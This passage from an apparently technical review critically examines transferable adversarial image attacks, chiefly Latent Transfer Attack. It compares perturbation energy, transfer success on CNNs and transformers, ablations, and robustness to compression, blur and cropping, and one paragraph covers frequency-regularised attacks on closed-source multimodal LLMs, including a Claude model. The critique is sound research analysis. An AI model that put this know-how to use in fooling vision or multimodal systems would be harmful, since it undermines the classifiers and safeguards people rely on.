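$$\mathrm{PSNR} = -10\log_{10}\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \delta_i^2\right) \ge -20\log_{10}\left(\frac{16}{255}\right) \approx 24.05\ \text{dB}$$

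The table shows the success rates of attacks made on a ResNet-50, averaged over four other CNNs and four transformers. P2FA, like BFA, works on a network's internal features, and DiffAttack uses a diffusion model, a kind of image generator. The last column converts PSNR to perturbation energy, scaled so that 1 is the most a strict limit of 16/255 allows. Latent Transfer Attack has an average PSNR of 22.26 dB, which is too low for all its images to respect that limit.

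| Attack | CNN targets | Transformer targets | PSNR | Energy relative to strict maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GI-FGSM | 62.9% | 29.6% | 25.86 dB | 0.66 |
| P2FA | 94.5% | 68.1% | 26.92 dB | 0.52 |
| BFA | 91.6% | 72.8% | 26.88 dB | 0.52 |
| DiffAttack | 50.0% | 41.9% | 23.31 dB | 1.19 |
| Latent Transfer Attack | 90.9% | 86.5% | 22.26 dB | 1.51 |

Latent Transfer Attack used almost three times as much energy as BFA. Some of that energy probably does little to fool models, because the autoencoder changes the photograph even without an attack. Encoding and decoding alone gives a PSNR of 25.98 dB, or 0.64 on the energy scale, and rarely fools a model. If the reconstruction error and the attack are unrelated, subtracting 0.64 from the total leaves 0.87 for the attack, which is within the strict limit but still about 1.7 times BFA's energy.

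Shaar and colleagues also varied the nominal budget from 4/255 to 32/255, and average success stayed between about 89.5 and 89.9 per cent. The budget probably does little to constrain the attack, though they take the result to mean that smaller budgets can work nearly as well. A strict limit of 4/255 requires a PSNR of at least 36 dB, and the autoencoder's output falls 10 dB short of that before the attack has changed anything.

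Shaar and colleagues got their best results with their largest perturbations. With VGG-16 as the surrogate, attack success averaged 98.4 per cent and was 93.7 per cent on the ViT. They suggest that this is because VGG-16 has simpler, more general features. But the PSNR was 18.75 dB, which means the perturbations had more than three times the energy that a strict limit allows and more than twice that of the ResNet-50 version. The higher success could therefore also be due to the larger perturbations.

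Perturbation size does not fully explain these results, though. DiffAttack's perturbations had more than twice BFA's energy but transferred much less well, so a large change made with an image generator is not enough for good transfer. Latent Transfer Attack's extra energy should also have helped it against CNNs, but it outperformed BFA only against transformers and defended models. Against five defences, it averaged 70.8 per cent with perturbations made on a ResNet-50, compared with 47.9 per cent for BFA, the strongest alternative. Low-frequency perturbations could produce this pattern if ViTs and defended models are more sensitive to low frequencies than ordinary CNNs.

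People can see these changes fairly easily. Shaar and colleagues showed eight participants 50 images from each method and asked whether each was original or modified. The participants judged 91.5 per cent of clean images to be original, compared with 57.0 per cent for DiffAttack, 19.2 per cent for GI-FGSM and 19.0 per cent for Latent Transfer Attack. The smoother changes made by Latent Transfer Attack were therefore no harder to detect than those made by GI-FGSM, which works in pixel space.

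### Which part of the attack helps

Shaar and colleagues also tested the method with parts of it switched on and off, again using a ResNet-50 surrogate. Energy is again relative to the maximum that a strict limit allows.

| Version | Average success | PSNR | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent optimisation alone | 96.8% | 19.87 dB | 2.62 |
| With averaging | 98.1% | 19.31 dB | 2.98 |
| With the budget penalty | 96.5% | 20.24 dB | 2.40 |
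| With smoothing | 82.0% | 22.98 dB | 1.28 |
| With smoothing and averaging | 90.3% | 22.06 dB | 1.58 |
| Full method | 89.9% | 22.26 dB | 1.51 |

Latent optimisation alone did better than the full method, so averaging over resizes and crops can't be necessary for high transfer at that size. Averaging added only 1.3 points to latent optimisation alone, although Shaar and colleagues call it the main driver of transfer. But there was little room for improvement at 96.8 per cent, and averaging added 8.3 points when the attack also used smoothing. In that case it also increased the energy by about a quarter, which may account for part of the gain.

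Smoothing lowered success by 14.8 points, though it should have helped if low frequencies cause the transfer. In a separate test, stronger smoothing reduced average success from 97.8 to 82.3 per cent, and Shaar and colleagues comment that it removes components critical to the attack. This is hard to reconcile with their explanation of why the method works. But smoothing also halved the energy of the perturbations, so the drop could be due to their smaller size rather than their frequency.

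Blurring the latent code isn't the same as blurring the image, because each position in the code corresponds to a block of eight by eight pixels, and the decoder can turn a single position into fine texture. The same caution applies to *IDATA* (2026), which changes only the low-frequency part of a diffusion model's latent code and reports a better balance between transfer and visibility.

The ablation therefore shows that large changes to an autoencoder's code transfer very well from a ResNet-50, but it does not show that their low frequencies are the reason. Shaar and colleagues did not test a high-frequency perturbation of the same size, or a pixel-space attack with the same averaging and energy.

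### Surviving compression, blur and cropping

The claim that smoother perturbations survive filtering has more support. *Contrastive Spectral Rectification* (2026) reports that removing middle and high frequencies abruptly changed how the image-text model CLIP represented attacked images, while its representations of clean images stayed stable. A filter removes less of an attack that puts less energy into those frequencies.

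Masatomo Yoshida and Masahiro Okuda's attack IFAP, published in December 2025, computes a perturbation from the model's gradients, then shapes it in the DCT domain to follow the spectrum of the photograph being attacked. A picture of a plain wall would receive mostly smooth changes, while a picture of gravel could receive more fine texture. In tests on images of house numbers, ordinary objects and textures, these perturbations looked more natural than those of earlier methods and withstood JPEG compression and blurring better, according to Doshisha University's *Stress-Testing AI Vision Systems* (2026). That makes sense, because a filter strong enough to remove the perturbation would also remove similar detail from the photograph. Survival may therefore depend on matching the image rather than on having as little high-frequency content as possible. However, surviving compression or blurring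 doesn't show that a perturbation will survive a shift or crop.

*Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) tests an attack that weakens the high frequencies in the gradient. The attack outperformed its predecessor by 9 to 16 percentage points after JPEG compression and centre cropping. The largest reported gain, 16.0 points on a Claude model, came with cropping. This is plausible because smooth patterns are less sensitive to small shifts. However, the newer attack may already have been ahead before cropping, so only the change in the gap would measure whether it survives cropping better.

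### A comparison that would settle the question

A decisive experiment would combine the masks of Sharma and colleagues with the averaging of Shaar and colleagues. The researcher would compute low-, middle- and high-frequency perturbations on an ordinary ResNet-50 surrogate, using the same number of free coefficients and steps and the same random resizes and crops for each. All three would have the same l2 norm, for example an average change of 8/255 per colour value, and no value could change by more than 16/255. The targets would include an ordinary CNN, an ordinary ViT and an adversarially trained network, and the success rates would count only images that each target had classified correctly before perturbation.

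The researcher would then test each perturbation before and after a plain resize, a plain crop and both together, and repeat every test without averaging during the attack. If low frequencies themselves improve transfer, the low-band perturbations should fool the ViT most often before any preprocessing. If they only improve survival, the three bands should perform equally well before the resize and differ after it. If the advantage comes from averaging, the gap between the bands should be much smaller when all three attacks use it. Repeating the experiment at several perturbation sizes would show how much of the low band's advantage remains when the perturbations are equally visible instead of equally large.

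An easier test could use the existing methods. BFA would need a budget of roughly 27/255 to match the energy of Latent Transfer Attack, assuming BFA's perturbations grow in proportion to the budget. If BFA still fell well short of Latent Transfer Attack on transformers with that budget and the same random resizes and crops, neither perturbation size nor averaging over resizes and crops could explain the difference. The remaining possible explanations would be the frequencies, the smaller search space and what the autoencoder learned from photographs, and only the experiment with masks could begin to separate them.
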